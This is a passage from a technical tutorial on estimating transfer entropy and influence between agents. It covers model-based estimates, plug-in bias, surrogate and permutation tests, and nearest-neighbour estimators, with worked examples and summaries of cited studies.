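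In *Social Cue Detection and Analysis Using Transfer Entropy*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2023) used a related design to find social cues between people, such as the reach that starts a handover. They trained one network to forecast a person's movement from that person's past and a second to forecast it from both people's pasts. Each forecast is a normal distribution. The estimated influence at each moment is the entropy of the first forecast minus the entropy of the second, and a sudden peak counts as a cue. They applied the method to people handing over objects, people following one another and 380 recorded trials of a newcomer approaching a group of three.

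Both entropies come from the networks, so overconfidence in their forecasts directly affects the estimate. With forecast variances of 2 and 0.8 in the continuous example, this method gives 0.458 nats, which is further from the true value than either estimate above.

It can also give negative values, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the use of continuous data and interpret as an absence of communication. Continuous data can't be the explanation, because average transfer entropy can't be negative for continuous data either. At a single step, however, the difference between two entropies can be negative even when influence is strong. Suppose the source plays 1 in 90 per cent of steps, and the target always plays 1 after a 1 but plays 0 or 1 with equal probability after a 0. The 0 raises the target's entropy from 0.286 to 1 bit, a difference of −0.714, but the KL divergence for that action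 is 1.198 bits, so a rule that counts only positive differences as influence would miss it.

Work on robot learning revealed two more ways to overestimate conditional mutual information. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests which variables in a robot's surroundings affect which others by comparing predictions made with and without each variable. A single network makes both predictions, with the variable's input masked to leave it out. The network scores the true next value of the predicted variable against randomly drawn alternatives instead of forecasting it directly.

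An earlier method trained an additional network to capture only what one variable adds to the others. That network also used the other variables, so it scored the true outcome highly even when the variable added nothing. Wang and colleagues replaced it with the difference between the scores with and without the variable. A second problem occurs when the outcome is almost certain, as with a block that stays put unless the robot touches it. The estimator reweights random alternatives to approximate the prediction without the variable, but if that prediction is very sharp, none of the alternatives may be close to a plausible outcome, and implausible ones get large weights. Penalising steep scores during training reduced this error. An agent that nearly always takes the same action would cause the same problem.

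With both corrections, the method correctly identified 90.5 per cent of the causal links in an environment with blocks and 85.5 per cent in one with tools. Networks that forecast the next state directly reached 87.5 and 82.6 per cent. These are averages over three runs, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two corrections.

### Actions the source rarely takes

A model can be accurate for the actions the source usually takes but wrong about the alternatives. Suppose the source in the discrete example plays a 1 on 99 per cent of steps, and the model ignores the source and always predicts a 1 with probability 0.75. Its guesses are correct 74.5 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for a perfect model, and its average loss is only 0.008 bits higher. But after a 0, the true probability of a 1 is 0.25, not 0.75. With equal weights on the two actions, the model therefore gives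 an influence of zero instead of 0.189 bits.

Held-out accuracy can't reveal this, because the held-out steps come from the same source and contain just as few zeros. If the source never plays 0, the two models have exactly the same loss, and the prediction after a 0 depends on the network's design and its starting values. The remedy is to have the source occasionally take random actions and to test the model separately on those steps.

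Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this trade-off with robots. Their measure, *causal action influence*, is the mutual information between an agent's action and the next state of an object, in a given situation s. The object takes the place of the target. A network predicts the mean and variance of the object's next state, which they assume to be normally distributed. They then draw K actions a₁ … a_K at random and calculate

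C(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D( q(s′ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ q(s′ | s, aₖ) )

Here s′ is the object's next state. The formula compares each action with an average that includes that action, so too few draws bias the result downwards. In the discrete example with a perfect model, two draws (K = 2) give an average of 0.094 bits, because half of all pairs contain the same action twice. Seitzer and colleagues used 64 draws.

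Seitzer and colleagues draw the actions uniformly, whatever the agent's own policy is. They prove that any policy that gives every action some chance leads to the same answer about whether influence exists. The choice of policy does affect the size of the influence, and with uniform actions the result describes what the agent could do in that situation more than what it usually does. Uniform sampling also requires the network to make predictions for actions that a trained agent may rarely take. Collecting data with random actions would solve that, but a robot arm moving at random seldom touches anything. They considered training only on steps with random actions, but got better models by using all the data and accepting some bias.

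They tested the measure in simulation, where they could establish independently when the agent was able to affect the object. They got this information directly from the simulator in a simple sliding task, and for a robot arm they calculated it from how far the gripper could move in one step. Their main score was the probability that the measure gives a higher value to a randomly chosen step with influence than to a randomly chosen step without it. The measure scored 1.00 on the sliding task and 0.97 on the robot arm. Checking for physical contact scored 0.89 and 0.79, and a method based on a network's attention weights was no better than chance. Detection was harder on data from a randomly moving arm, where influence was possible in only 3.3 per cent of steps.

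These are good results for detecting whether there is influence, but they don't show whether the estimates are the right size, since doubling every value would leave the score unchanged. Seitzer and colleagues also assumed that the network sees the whole state, and found that deep networks sometimes fail to detect an action's effect at all.

Fixed datasets make the coverage problem worse, because nobody can collect the missing actions. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, applied the same measure to recorded robot demonstrations. When an object's influence score fell below a threshold, they treated the object as outside the robot's control and created new training examples by swapping in its state from another recording. After a swap, the robot might be able to affect the object. They chose not to check for this,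 because the measure is error-prone outside its training data, and accepted a small share of impossible examples instead.

### A target whose policy changes

Agents that learn together keep changing their policies, so a model of another agent is always somewhat out of date. Suppose the target in the discrete example copies the source for a while and then stops responding to it. Until the model learns the new behavior, the implied influence stays at 0.189 bits, although the true value is zero, and the gain on new steps drops to −0.208 bits.

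Whether an investigator detects a change in the target's behavior depends on how they choose the held-out data. Suppose the target copies the source with probability 0.75 in the first half of a log and does the opposite with probability 0.75 in the second half. A model trained on a random sample of steps learns that the target copies half the time. Its predictions match the observed frequencies on the remaining steps, and both estimates are zero, even though the source had 0.189 bits of influence throughout. If the investigator instead trains the model on the first half and tests it on the second, the gain is −0.604 bits, which makes the change obvious.

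Testing in time order detects an outdated model but doesn't update it. Training only on recent steps keeps the model closer to the other agent's present policy, but leaves less data to learn from.

Experiments on agent modelling have often avoided agents that learn at the same time. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), trained their models against ten fixed policies in each of three environments and left simultaneous learning to future work. Jaques and colleagues trained all their agents together, but judged the outcome by the agents' rewards, which are only indirect evidence of how accurate the influence estimates were.

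### What the model cannot see

A missing observation can make influence look smaller than it is. Suppose a light that only the target can see is on at random half the time. The target copies the source exactly when the light is on and tosses a coin when it is off. If the model's inputs leave out the light, the target appears to copy the source 75 per cent of the time, as in the discrete example, and both estimates are 0.189 bits. If the light is included, the influence is 1 bit in half of the steps and zero in the others, or 0.5 bits on average. The model's predictions are correct given its inputs, so testing it on the same observations will not reveal the problem.

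Missing observations can also make one agent appear to influence another when it does not. In the earlier case, where a hidden signal drives both agents, the held-out gain is a full bit. The good held-out accuracy misleads the investigator because it comes from the confounding.

Papoudakis and colleagues studied how much a model can recover from limited observations. During training, their network learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from the modelling agent's own. After training, it uses only the modelling agent's observations and actions. In one environment, two agents must each reach a landmark of their own colour, but each sees only the other's colour and must learn its own from messages. After ten steps, the network identified the partner's actions and the agent's own colour with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

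The agent learned its own colour partly by experiment. In one episode, it first assumed it was blue and headed for the blue landmark. It then sent several different messages and worked out from its partner's reactions that it was red. In the other two environments, the modelled agent was often out of sight, and predictions of its actions were less accurate. Papoudakis and colleagues add that if the other agent's actions never affect what the modelling agent sees, the network can learn only an average over everything the other agent might be doing. Influence estimates from such a network will miss any response that differs between kinds of target. This gives some support to the visibility rule.

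### Higher rewards are weak evidence of a good model

Developers usually model other agents to improve performance, so they report rewards more often than the accuracy of influence estimates. In the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, groups whose agents used learned models finished with a collective reward of 392 in the game Cleanup, compared with 190 for groups with direct policy access. In the game Harvest, the groups with learned models did worse, finishing with 588 compared with 1,073. Learned estimates can hardly be more accurate than exact ones, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the Cleanup result. The reason may be that every agent could influence every other with learned models, whereas only one agent in Cleanup and three in Harvest could act as influencers with policy access.

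Learning to predict other agents can improve an agent's performance even if the predictions are never used. Jaques and colleagues also tested agents that learned to predict the others but received no reward for influence. These agents did better than agents without a model, possibly because the prediction task improved how the network represents the game. Adding the influence reward improved performance further.

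The term "influence estimation" can be used loosely. For example, in *Scalable Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Collective Influence Estimation*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three robot arms lift a disk together without communicating. Each arm has a small network that summarises the other arms' combined effect on the disk in two numbers, however many arms there are. Predicting the movements of the other two arms would take six numbers, and more with every arm added. In simulation, nine of ten training runs succeeded, compared with ten of ten when a single controller ran all three arms. Without the extra network, the arms failed to learn the task adequately.

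Luo and colleagues train the network to raise the arm's own predicted reward and never compare its output with what the other arms do, so the two numbers don't estimate influence in the sense used here. The network's only input is the height and tilt of the disk, which the arm's policy already receives, so it can't add any information about the other arms. The network does improve training, but the improvement must come from its structure or the way it learns.

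Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tried to separate such training benefits from the value of the predictions. In their game, two agents compete for food on a grid and see only their immediate surroundings. A network trained on where opponents ended up gives one learner a map of where its opponent is probably heading. After training, the researchers blanked out the map and measured how much worse the learner performed.

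On the map with scattered food, blanking the input map removed the model's entire advantage in five of the six settings where both learners trained well. In one of these five, which had the shortest range of vision, a lead of 0.64 items of food became a deficit of 0.47. In settings where the learner without a model trained poorly, the learner with a model usually stayed well ahead even with the input map blanked, so much of its advantage came from more stable training. Each setting had only three runs, and some of the losses may have occurred because a blank map is an unfamiliar input.

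The model's advantage nearly disappeared in the well-trained settings when the opponent tried to reach the food nearest to the learner. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's goal depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows. But that dependence also means the learner strongly influences the opponent, so a model can be of little use to the learner when there is the most influence to measure.

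## How much does a short trajectory inflate the estimate?

The plug-in estimator works from counts, so an investigator who has only a log of discrete actions doesn't need a neural network. It also measures influence as a gain in prediction, with a table of frequencies as the model, but it tests the table on the same steps that supplied the counts. A table that includes the source never fits those steps worse than one that leaves it out, and almost always fits them better, even if the source has no influence.

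Suppose the target ignores the source and plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, leaving aside the target's own past for now. In 100 steps, the source plays each action 50 times, and the target plays 1 after 28 of the zeros and 22 of the ones. The observed frequencies are 0.56 and 0.44, so the formula gives 1 − H(0.56) = 0.010 bits. The estimate is zero only if the two counts match, which happens in about 8 per cent of such logs.

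### Deriving the bias

Walker and Newhall (2018), in *Inferring Information Flow in Spike-train Data Sets using a Trial-Shuffle Method*, work out a simpler case first: estimating the entropy of a coin from n tosses. The entropy curve bends downwards, so errors in the estimated probability p̂ lower the entropy on average. A Taylor expansion gives the size of the effect:

E[H(p̂)] ≈ H(p) + ½ H″(p) Var(p̂)

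= H(p) − ½ · [1 / (p(1 − p))] · [p(1 − p) / n]

= H(p) − 1/(2n) nats

The coin's probability cancels out, so the shortfall is the same for fair and biased coins. With *a* possible outcomes instead of two, the shortfall is (*a* − 1)/(2*n*).

Transfer entropy is the difference between two conditional entropies, each of which is a weighted average of ordinary entropies, one per history. If the target has a actions and the source has b, there are aᵏ target histories and bˡ source histories. A history that occurs n times among N triples has a shortfall of (a − 1)/(2n) and a weight of n/N, so it lowers the average by (a − 1)/(2N) however often it occurs. The entropy without the source covers aᵏ histories, and the entropy with the source covers aᵏbˡ. The second one therefore has the larger shortfall, and because the formula subtracts it, the result is too high:

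E[T̂] − T ≈ aᵏbˡ(a − 1)/(2N) − aᵏ(a − 1)/(2N) = d/(2N) nats

d = aᵏ × (bˡ − 1) × (a − 1)

Here d is the number of extra probabilities the investigator has to estimate when the table includes the source. The correction that Chen and colleagues used for language models is the special case with two outcomes and a single target history.

Walker and Newhall simulated 50 unconnected neurons to test how the estimate depends on recording length. The average estimated transfer entropy was positive, and in longer recordings it fell in inverse proportion to length. In another simulation with 200 unconnected neurons, the estimates rose sharply with the neurons' firing rates. The formula alone doesn't predict this, because d includes every possible history. A neuron that rarely fires produces only a few of them, so its bias is smaller. Comparing raw estimates across pairs can therefore make the most active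 agents look the most influential.

### How the estimate varies without influence

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, derived the distribution of the estimate for long logs. Multiplying the plug-in estimate in nats by 2N gives the log-likelihood ratio, a standard statistic for comparing a model with a simpler version of itself. If there is no influence, the distribution of this statistic approaches a *chi-squared distribution* with d degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables. Its mean is d, so the average estimate is again d/(2N).

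This distribution depends only on the numbers of actions and the history lengths, so it gives a significance threshold without simulation. In the discrete example with one past step, d is 2, and the probability that 100 triples without influence give an estimate above t nats is about e^(−100t). One such log in twenty will therefore give an estimate above 0.030 nats, or 0.043 bits. Measurements of the reverse direction, where the true value is zero, will occasionally be this large.

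With influence, the statistic approaches a non-central chi-squared distribution with mean d + 2NT, so the bias is still d/(2N). Barnett and Bossomaier caution that this approximation needs more data than the one without influence. They simulated two agents that each copied the other some of the time, with 100,000 runs at each of several lengths, and the estimates without influence matched their predicted distribution at shorter lengths.

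In *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality*, Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015) proved similar results for agents whose next actions depend on a fixed number of past steps. Their measure also counts the source's action in the same step as the target's, which would raise d from 2 to 6 in the discrete example. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/N when the source has no influence on the target, but only in proportion to 1/√N when it does. No estimator can improve on the 1/√N rate in general.

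In the discrete example, which has one past step and two actions, the standard error with 100 triples is 0.069 bits, nearly five times the bias. As the history gets longer, bias quickly becomes a bigger problem than chance variation.

### What longer histories cost

The table applies the bias formula to the discrete example, where the true value is 0.189 bits. Both agents have the same history length.

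| Past steps of each agent | d | Bias with 100 triples (bits) | Bias with 1,000 triples (bits) | Triples needed for a bias below a tenth of the true value (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 77 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.087 | 0.009 | 460 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.404 | 0.040 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 992 | 7.156 | 0.716 | 38,000 |

More actions have a similar effect. If both agents have five actions, d is already 80 with a single past step.

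With three past steps and 100 triples, the predicted bias is more than twice the true value. With five past steps, it is over 7 bits, which is impossible because a target with two actions has at most 1 bit of entropy. The formula assumes that every history occurs many times. Three past steps of each agent make 64 joint histories, so each occurs only 1.6 times on average, and the target's next action always looks perfectly predictable after a history that occurs once.

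We can calculate the actual averages by treating the triples as independent draws. A target that ignores the source gets an average estimate of 0.435 bits, a little more than the formula's 0.404. A target that copies the source three times out of four gets 0.492 bits, well below the formula's 0.593. Copying ties the target's past to the source's past, which makes some joint histories common and others rare. The common ones occur often enough to show that the target is not fully predictable. The long history inflates both estimates and hides most of the difference between the two targets, whose averages are only 0.057 bits apart.

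### When the history is too short

Using only one past step avoids this bias but can introduce a worse error. Suppose the target repeats its own action from two steps earlier with probability 0.75 and otherwise does the opposite. The source copies the target's previous action and has no influence on the target. With one step of history, the target's last action doesn't help predict its next one, but the source's last action does, because it is a copy of what the target did one step earlier. The estimate therefore approaches 0.189 bits, the same value as in the discrete example. With two steps of target history, the true value is zero.

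More data will not fix the error caused by too short a history window, and will make the inflated estimate more statistically significant. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou show that when the window covers the two agents' joint memory but is too short for the target on its own, the estimate can only be too high. Wibral and colleagues add that poorly chosen histories have produced false findings and reversed the apparent direction of transfer. In the example, the source follows the target, but the estimate from a short history shows influence in both directions.

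A source history that is too short lowers the estimate instead of inflating it. If the target responds to what the source did two steps ago, and the source acts at random, an estimate that uses only the source's last action will approach zero.

Lizier recommends lengthening the target's history before the source's, because the estimate should attribute to the source only what the target's own past can't predict. One way to choose the length k is to estimate how much information the target's past gives about its next action, called *active information storage*, for several values of k. The true value stops rising once k covers the target's memory, but bias makes the plug-in estimate keep rising, so the investigator has to correct the bias before looking for the peak. Barnett and Bossomaier suggest using information criteria instead, which score a model on its fit to the data, with a penalty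 for each extra parameter.

If the delay between the source's action and the target's response is unknown, trying several delays and keeping the largest estimate adds another upward bias. Walker and Newhall chose the delay this way for each pair of neurons. In the discrete example with 100 triples and no influence, the largest of 20 independent estimates averages 0.052 bits, compared with 0.014 for a single estimate. Any baseline therefore has to be computed with the same search over delays.

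### Correcting the entropies

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds the missing (m − 1)/(2N) to each estimated entropy, where m is the number of possible outcomes. For transfer entropy, this amounts to subtracting d/(2N). In the discrete example with one past step, it lowers the average estimate from about 0.203 bits to the true 0.189.

Investigators usually don't know which combinations are possible, so the common version of the correction counts only those that occurred. This matters in short logs. With three past steps and 100 triples, subtracting the full 0.404 bits leaves 0.031 for the target that ignores the source and 0.088 for the one that copies it, which is less than half the real influence. Counting only the observed combinations removes 0.078 bits on average for the target that ignores the source, leaving a large estimate of 0.357 where there is no influence.

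Resampling can estimate the bias without a formula. The *bootstrap* draws N samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the estimate, and repeats this many times. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, subtract the average resampled value from twice the original estimate. Resampling adds chance patterns to those already in the data, so the average exceeds the original estimate by roughly that estimate's own bias. DeDeo and colleagues intend the method for datasets with at least as many samples as possible outcomes. With three past steps, the discrete example has 128 combinations of histories and next action, so 100 triples are too few.

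They used it to measure how far insurgent violence in the neighbouring Afghan provinces of Kandahar and Helmand moved together in 2007. They assigned each day in each province one of four severity levels. The mutual information between the provinces on the same day was 0.04 ± 0.02 bits after correction. With four levels per province and 365 days, the first-order bias is 9/730 nats, or 0.018 bits, so the uncorrected value would have been almost 50% higher.

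The spread of the resampled values also gives a confidence interval. For the discrete example with one past step and 100 triples, a 95 per cent interval would typically run from about 0.05 to 0.32 bits. But these intervals are misleading when influence is absent or very weak. Resampled plug-in estimates are never negative and almost always positive, so an uncorrected interval will nearly always exclude zero even when the true value is zero. The corrected estimate can be negative even though the true value can't, but setting negative values to zero would bring back some of the bias. To test whether there is any influence, the investigator needs to compare the estimate with estimates from data in which there is none.

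### Making data with no influence

*Surrogate data* is a copy of the log altered to remove any influence of the source on the target. A good surrogate preserves everything else, including the source's histories and the relation between the target's past and its next action.

Lizier describes three ways to do this. The investigator can shuffle the source histories among the triples, keeping each history intact. They can shift the source's record in time, moving whatever runs past the end to the beginning. Or, with several runs, they can pair the source from one run with the target from another. Shuffling the source's individual actions before building the histories is a mistake if the histories are longer than one step, because it creates sequences that the source would never produce.

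*Effective transfer entropy* is the estimate from the real data minus the average estimate from shuffled surrogates. The true value for the surrogates is zero, so any nonzero estimate for them is an error. Marschinski and Kantz introduced the measure in *Analysing the information flow between financial time series* (2002), where they looked for information flow between the Dow Jones and the German DAX index.

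Subtracting the surrogate average assumes that the error is equally large in the real data. This is nearly true for the discrete example with one past step, where the corrected average is close to the true value of 0.189 bits. With three past steps and 100 triples, the surrogates average 0.435 bits and the real data 0.492, so the effective transfer entropy is 0.057 bits, less than a third of the true value. A low effective transfer entropy from a short log with long histories is therefore weak evidence that influence is low.

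A positive value is also weak evidence of influence. In the discrete example with one past step and no influence, the estimate exceeds the surrogate average by chance in about 37 per cent of logs.

In *On the Practical Estimation and Interpretation of Rényi Transfer Entropy*, Tabachová, Jizba and colleagues (2026) apply the same subtraction to a generalised measure with an adjustable parameter α. Values of α below 1 give more weight to rare events, and α = 1 gives ordinary transfer entropy. They point out that an investigator can shuffle the target instead, depending on which agent's data cause more of the bias. Subtraction can't make up for events that hardly appear in the data, though. When they estimated the Rényi entropy of a three-dimensional normal distribution, 1,000 samples were enough for α above 1. For α below 1, a million samples gave reliable results only down to about 0.5.

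### Permutation p-values

Instead of subtracting the surrogates' average, the investigator can check how many surrogates match the real estimate. The *permutation p-value* is the share of surrogates whose estimate is at least as large as the one from the real data. Wollstadt, Martínez-Zarzuela and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Transfer Entropy Analysis of Non-Stationary Neural Time Series*, use this plain share. A common variant counts the real data as one more surrogate:

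p = (1 + number of surrogates with T̂ₛ ≥ T̂) / (1 + R)

Here R is the number of surrogates and T̂ₛ is the estimate from one of them. The added 1 prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of surrogates could justify. With 99 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

A p-value of 0.01 means that if there were no influence, an estimate at least this large would occur about one time in a hundred. It doesn't mean there is a 1 per cent chance that influence is absent, and it doesn't measure the size of the influence. In the discrete example, an estimate of 0.189 bits has a p-value of about 0.07 with 20 triples and about two in a million with 100.

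The chi-squared distribution gives p-values without surrogates, but Lizier notes that for discrete data the approximation improves much more slowly as the sample grows when some actions are far more common than others. An agent that has settled into a routine produces this kind of data. Permutation tests also work for estimators whose distribution has no known formula, but they are only as reliable as their surrogates, and they assume stationarity.

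### Why successive steps are not independent samples

Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each repeats its own last action with probability 0.9. An investigator leaves out the target's past and measures the mutual information between the source's action and the target's next one. With 100 pairs, the bias formula for this table (d = 1) gives 0.007 bits. But both agents repeat actions in long stretches, so one chance overlap can count as ten or so agreements. The 100 pairs are worth about 22 independent ones, and the average estimate is about 0.033 bits.

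Shuffling the source's actions one by one would break up the stretches, so the surrogates would average only 0.007 bits. A test designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate would then have a rate of about 36 per cent. Rotating the source's record keeps the stretches and largely avoids the problem, although a short log has few rotations that differ substantially.

Including the target's last action also solves the problem here, because the target then has no memory left that the source could match by chance. This is why the chi-squared result can use the full number of triples even though successive triples overlap. The result requires a history that covers the target's whole memory, and an investigator can rarely be sure of that.

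The same dependence makes bootstrap intervals too narrow if the investigator resamples single steps. DeDeo and colleagues draw their samples independently, but they note that harsh winters could suppress violence in both provinces for months. Days within a season are similar, so 365 days probably contain less information than 365 independent observations. The true uncertainty may therefore be larger than 0.02 bits. Resampling blocks of successive steps is safer if the blocks are longer than the agents' memory.

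Walker and Newhall compared several kinds of surrogate on simulated networks of 50 neurons in two groups. Connections ran from the first group to the second but not back. Each simulation had 64 runs, and the researchers tested each pair of neurons at the 5 per cent level. The table gives the percentage of unconnected pairs in which each method found influence, for three network settings.

| How the surrogates were made | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
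|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing neurons from different runs | 7.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Shuffling the intervals between spikes | 10.0 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Moving each spike by a small random amount | 4.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Moving each spike to a random time | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

Moving spikes to random times gave few false alarms in the first two settings, but it also found the fewest real connections. Pairing neurons from different runs and shuffling the intervals were the two methods that found the most, and pairing gave fewer false alarms than shuffling in every setting. Walker and Newhall suspect these two methods work best because they preserve more of each neuron's timing.

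### Many short runs or one long run

Separate runs make these problems easier to handle. If each run starts afresh, the runs are independent even though the steps within them are not. The investigator can then resample whole runs to get a confidence interval, without guessing how long the agents' memory lasts.

Pairing a source from one run with a target from another also provides a good surrogate, because the source cannot have influenced the target, yet both records keep their natural timing. Walker and Newhall point out that this baseline also includes any correlation the task itself produces. For example, if two agents always speed up near the end of a game, they will do so in mismatched runs too, so the shared schedule won't look like influence. But two agents that respond to a random event within one run will still appear connected, because that event is missing from the other runs.

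Short runs are especially helpful when behaviour changes in the same way during every run, because a long log would mix the phases together. Wollstadt and colleagues pool the same moment across many repetitions, which gives a separate estimate for each moment without assuming stationarity within a run. If there are too few repetitions, they also pool neighbouring moments, which reduces time resolution. The method needs a new estimate for every surrogate, which takes a lot of computation with their nearest-neighbour estimator. They calculated that analysing one experimental condition for 15 people would take 8,200 hours, and they made the computation 50 times faster with a graphics processor.

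The bias depends heavily on how the runs are combined. With one past step, a run of 11 steps gives 10 triples, so a hundred runs give 1,000. Estimating transfer entropy separately in each run and averaging the results leaves a bias of about 0.14 bits by the formula, the same as for a single run. Adding up the counts from all the runs before calculating reduces the bias to 0.001 bits. Walker and Newhall estimate transfer entropy separately for each run, but they compare these estimates with others from mismatched runs of the same length, which have a similar bias.

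Short runs waste some data because the first steps of each run lack a complete history. If the history is three steps long, a hundred runs of 10 steps give 700 triples, while one run of 1,000 steps gives 997. One long run is better if the agents' behaviour is stable and their memory is long, since short runs may end before a delayed response appears.

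## How do nearest-neighbour estimators work in continuous spaces?

Positions and velocities almost never repeat exactly, so an investigator can't estimate their probabilities by counting how often each value occurs. Sorting the values into bins makes counting possible, but the estimated influence is then too low if the bins are too wide and too high if they are too narrow.

Both errors appear in the continuous example. The target's next value has the same sign as the source's last value with probability 0.75, so splitting each variable into a negative and a positive bin reproduces the discrete example and lowers the transfer entropy from 0.5 bits to 0.189 bits. Ten equally filled bins per variable reduce it much less, but with 1,000 triples the plug-in bias formula gives an excess of 0.405 nats, more than the true value of 0.347 nats (0.5 bits).

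Binning becomes impractical for longer histories because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with history length. *Exact computation of Transfer Entropy with Path Weight Sampling* (Das and ten Wolde, 2025) gives this number as b^(2h + 1) for b bins and h past steps of each agent, so ten bins and five steps produce a hundred billion combinations.

Nearest-neighbour estimators widen a box around each data point until it holds a fixed number of points. Another method fixes the width of the box and counts the points inside, but Lizier warns that the result depends heavily on the width, because narrow boxes are nearly empty and wide ones blur the detail.

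### From a distance to an entropy

Kozachenko and Leonenko published the basic method in 1987. It measures the distance ε from each of the N data points to its K-th nearest neighbour, where K is a small number chosen in advance. (K is usually written k, but here k is the target's history length.) The distance is shorter where the data are denser. In the version below, the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate, so in d dimensions the region within ε of a point is a box with sides of 2ε and volume (2ε)^d.

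The probability P of a new point landing in that box is unknown, but the average of its logarithm is the same for every continuous distribution:

E[ln P] = ψ(K) − ψ(N)

Here ψ is the *digamma function*. For whole numbers it starts at ψ(1) = −0.577 and follows the rule ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, and for large n it is close to ln n. If the density is roughly constant inside the box, it equals P divided by the volume. Entropy is minus the average log density, so

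Ĥ = ψ(N) − ψ(K) + d × (average of ln 2ε)

Using the digamma function ψ(K) instead of ln K matters when K is small. With K = 1, ln K would leave an error of 0.577 nats no matter how much data there was. With ψ(K), the remaining error comes from assuming that density is constant within each box, and it shrinks as more data make the boxes smaller.

### Reusing one distance

Transfer entropy is a combination of four entropies:

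T(X→Y) = H(y, x) − H(y′, y, x) + H(y′, y) − H(y)

Estimating the four entropies separately with the same K works badly because the size of the neighbourhood depends on the number of dimensions. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a unit cube, a box with sides of 0.1 holds one of them on average, but on a single axis an interval of 0.001 holds one on average. The constant-density assumption therefore causes errors of different sizes in the four terms, and Wollstadt and colleagues explain that these errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

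Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger addressed this problem for mutual information in 2004. They fix K only in the largest space, measure the distance ε to the K-th neighbour there, and count how many points lie within ε in each smaller space. If n points lie closer than ε in a smaller space, ε is roughly the distance to the (n + 1)-th neighbour there, so ψ(n + 1) replaces ψ(K) in the entropy formula. The boxes now have the same width in every space, so the errors partly cancel.

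Frenzel and Pompe extended the method to conditional mutual information in 2007, which made it usable for transfer entropy. The terms with ln 2ε and ψ(N) cancel exactly across the four entropies, leaving

T̂ = ψ(K) + average of [ ψ(n_y + 1) − ψ(n_y′y + 1) − ψ(n_yx + 1) ]

The average runs over all N triples. For each triple:

- ε is the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour when y′, y and x all count.
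- n_y is the number of other triples whose y differs from its own by less than ε.
- n_y′y is the number whose y′ and y both differ by less than ε.
- n_yx is the number whose y and x both differ by less than ε.

The result is in nats. Replacing ψ with the logarithm shows what the formula does, because each contribution is then roughly

ln [ (K / n_yx) / (n_y′y / n_y) ]

The numerator is the share of triples with similar pasts for both agents that also have a similar next value. The denominator is the same share among triples where only the target's past must be similar. Their ratio estimates p(y′ | y, x) / p(y′ | y), the ratio in Schreiber's definition.

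Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger proposed a second version, with a separate distance for each variable and extra correction terms. Lizier recommends it only for very large samples.

### Seven points by hand

The table applies the formula with K = 1 to seven triples of the kind that the continuous example produces.

| Triple | y′ | y | x | ε | n_y | n_y′y | n_yx | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
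| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.833 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| C | −1.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.583 |
| D | 1.2 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| E | −0.7 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.583 |
| F | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | −0.917 |

Take triple A. Its nearest neighbour is B, which differs from it by 0.3 in y′, 0.4 in y and 0.3 in x, so ε is 0.4. C, E and G have a y less than 0.4 away from A's, which makes n_y = 3. (B is exactly 0.4 away and doesn't count.) None of the three also has a similar y′, so n_y′y = 0. Only G has a similar x, so n_yx = 1. The contribution is

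ψ(1) + ψ(4) − ψ(1) − ψ(2) = −0.577 + 1.256 + 0.577 − 0.423 = 0.833 nats

The seven contributions average 0.369 nats, which is close to the true value of 0.347 only by luck. Without triple G, the other six would average 0.861 nats.

### Why estimates can be negative

In triple G the source's value was 0.6, which made a positive response more likely, but the target went to −0.9. Knowing the source would have made the forecast worse, so the contribution would be negative even with the true probabilities, at −0.576 nats.

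The nearest-neighbour estimate can be negative even though the true average over all triples cannot, because the estimate combines digamma functions of several counts and the negative terms can outweigh the positive ones. If the source has no influence, an unbiased estimator averages zero across logs, so positive estimates in some logs must be balanced by negative estimates in others. Slightly negative values are therefore normal, although the plug-in estimator never produces them.

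The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative, as it is for a normal variable with a standard deviation below 0.24. This is harmless because the units cancel in transfer entropy. But Tabachová and colleagues, who estimate the four entropies separately, point out that a very small K in a dense region can also wrongly produce a negative entropy, because the distances become extremely short.

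### Settings that change the answer

Using a small number of neighbours, K, keeps the boxes small, which reduces bias, while a larger K averages over more points and reduces variance. Lizier describes the estimates as fairly stable from K = 4 upwards. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) used K = 3 to measure influence between Twitter users and found that the choice made little difference. A common rule for estimating entropies sets K to the square root of the sample size, but Tabachová and colleagues object that it ignores how unevenly the data are spread, since sparse regions need a smaller K than dense ones.

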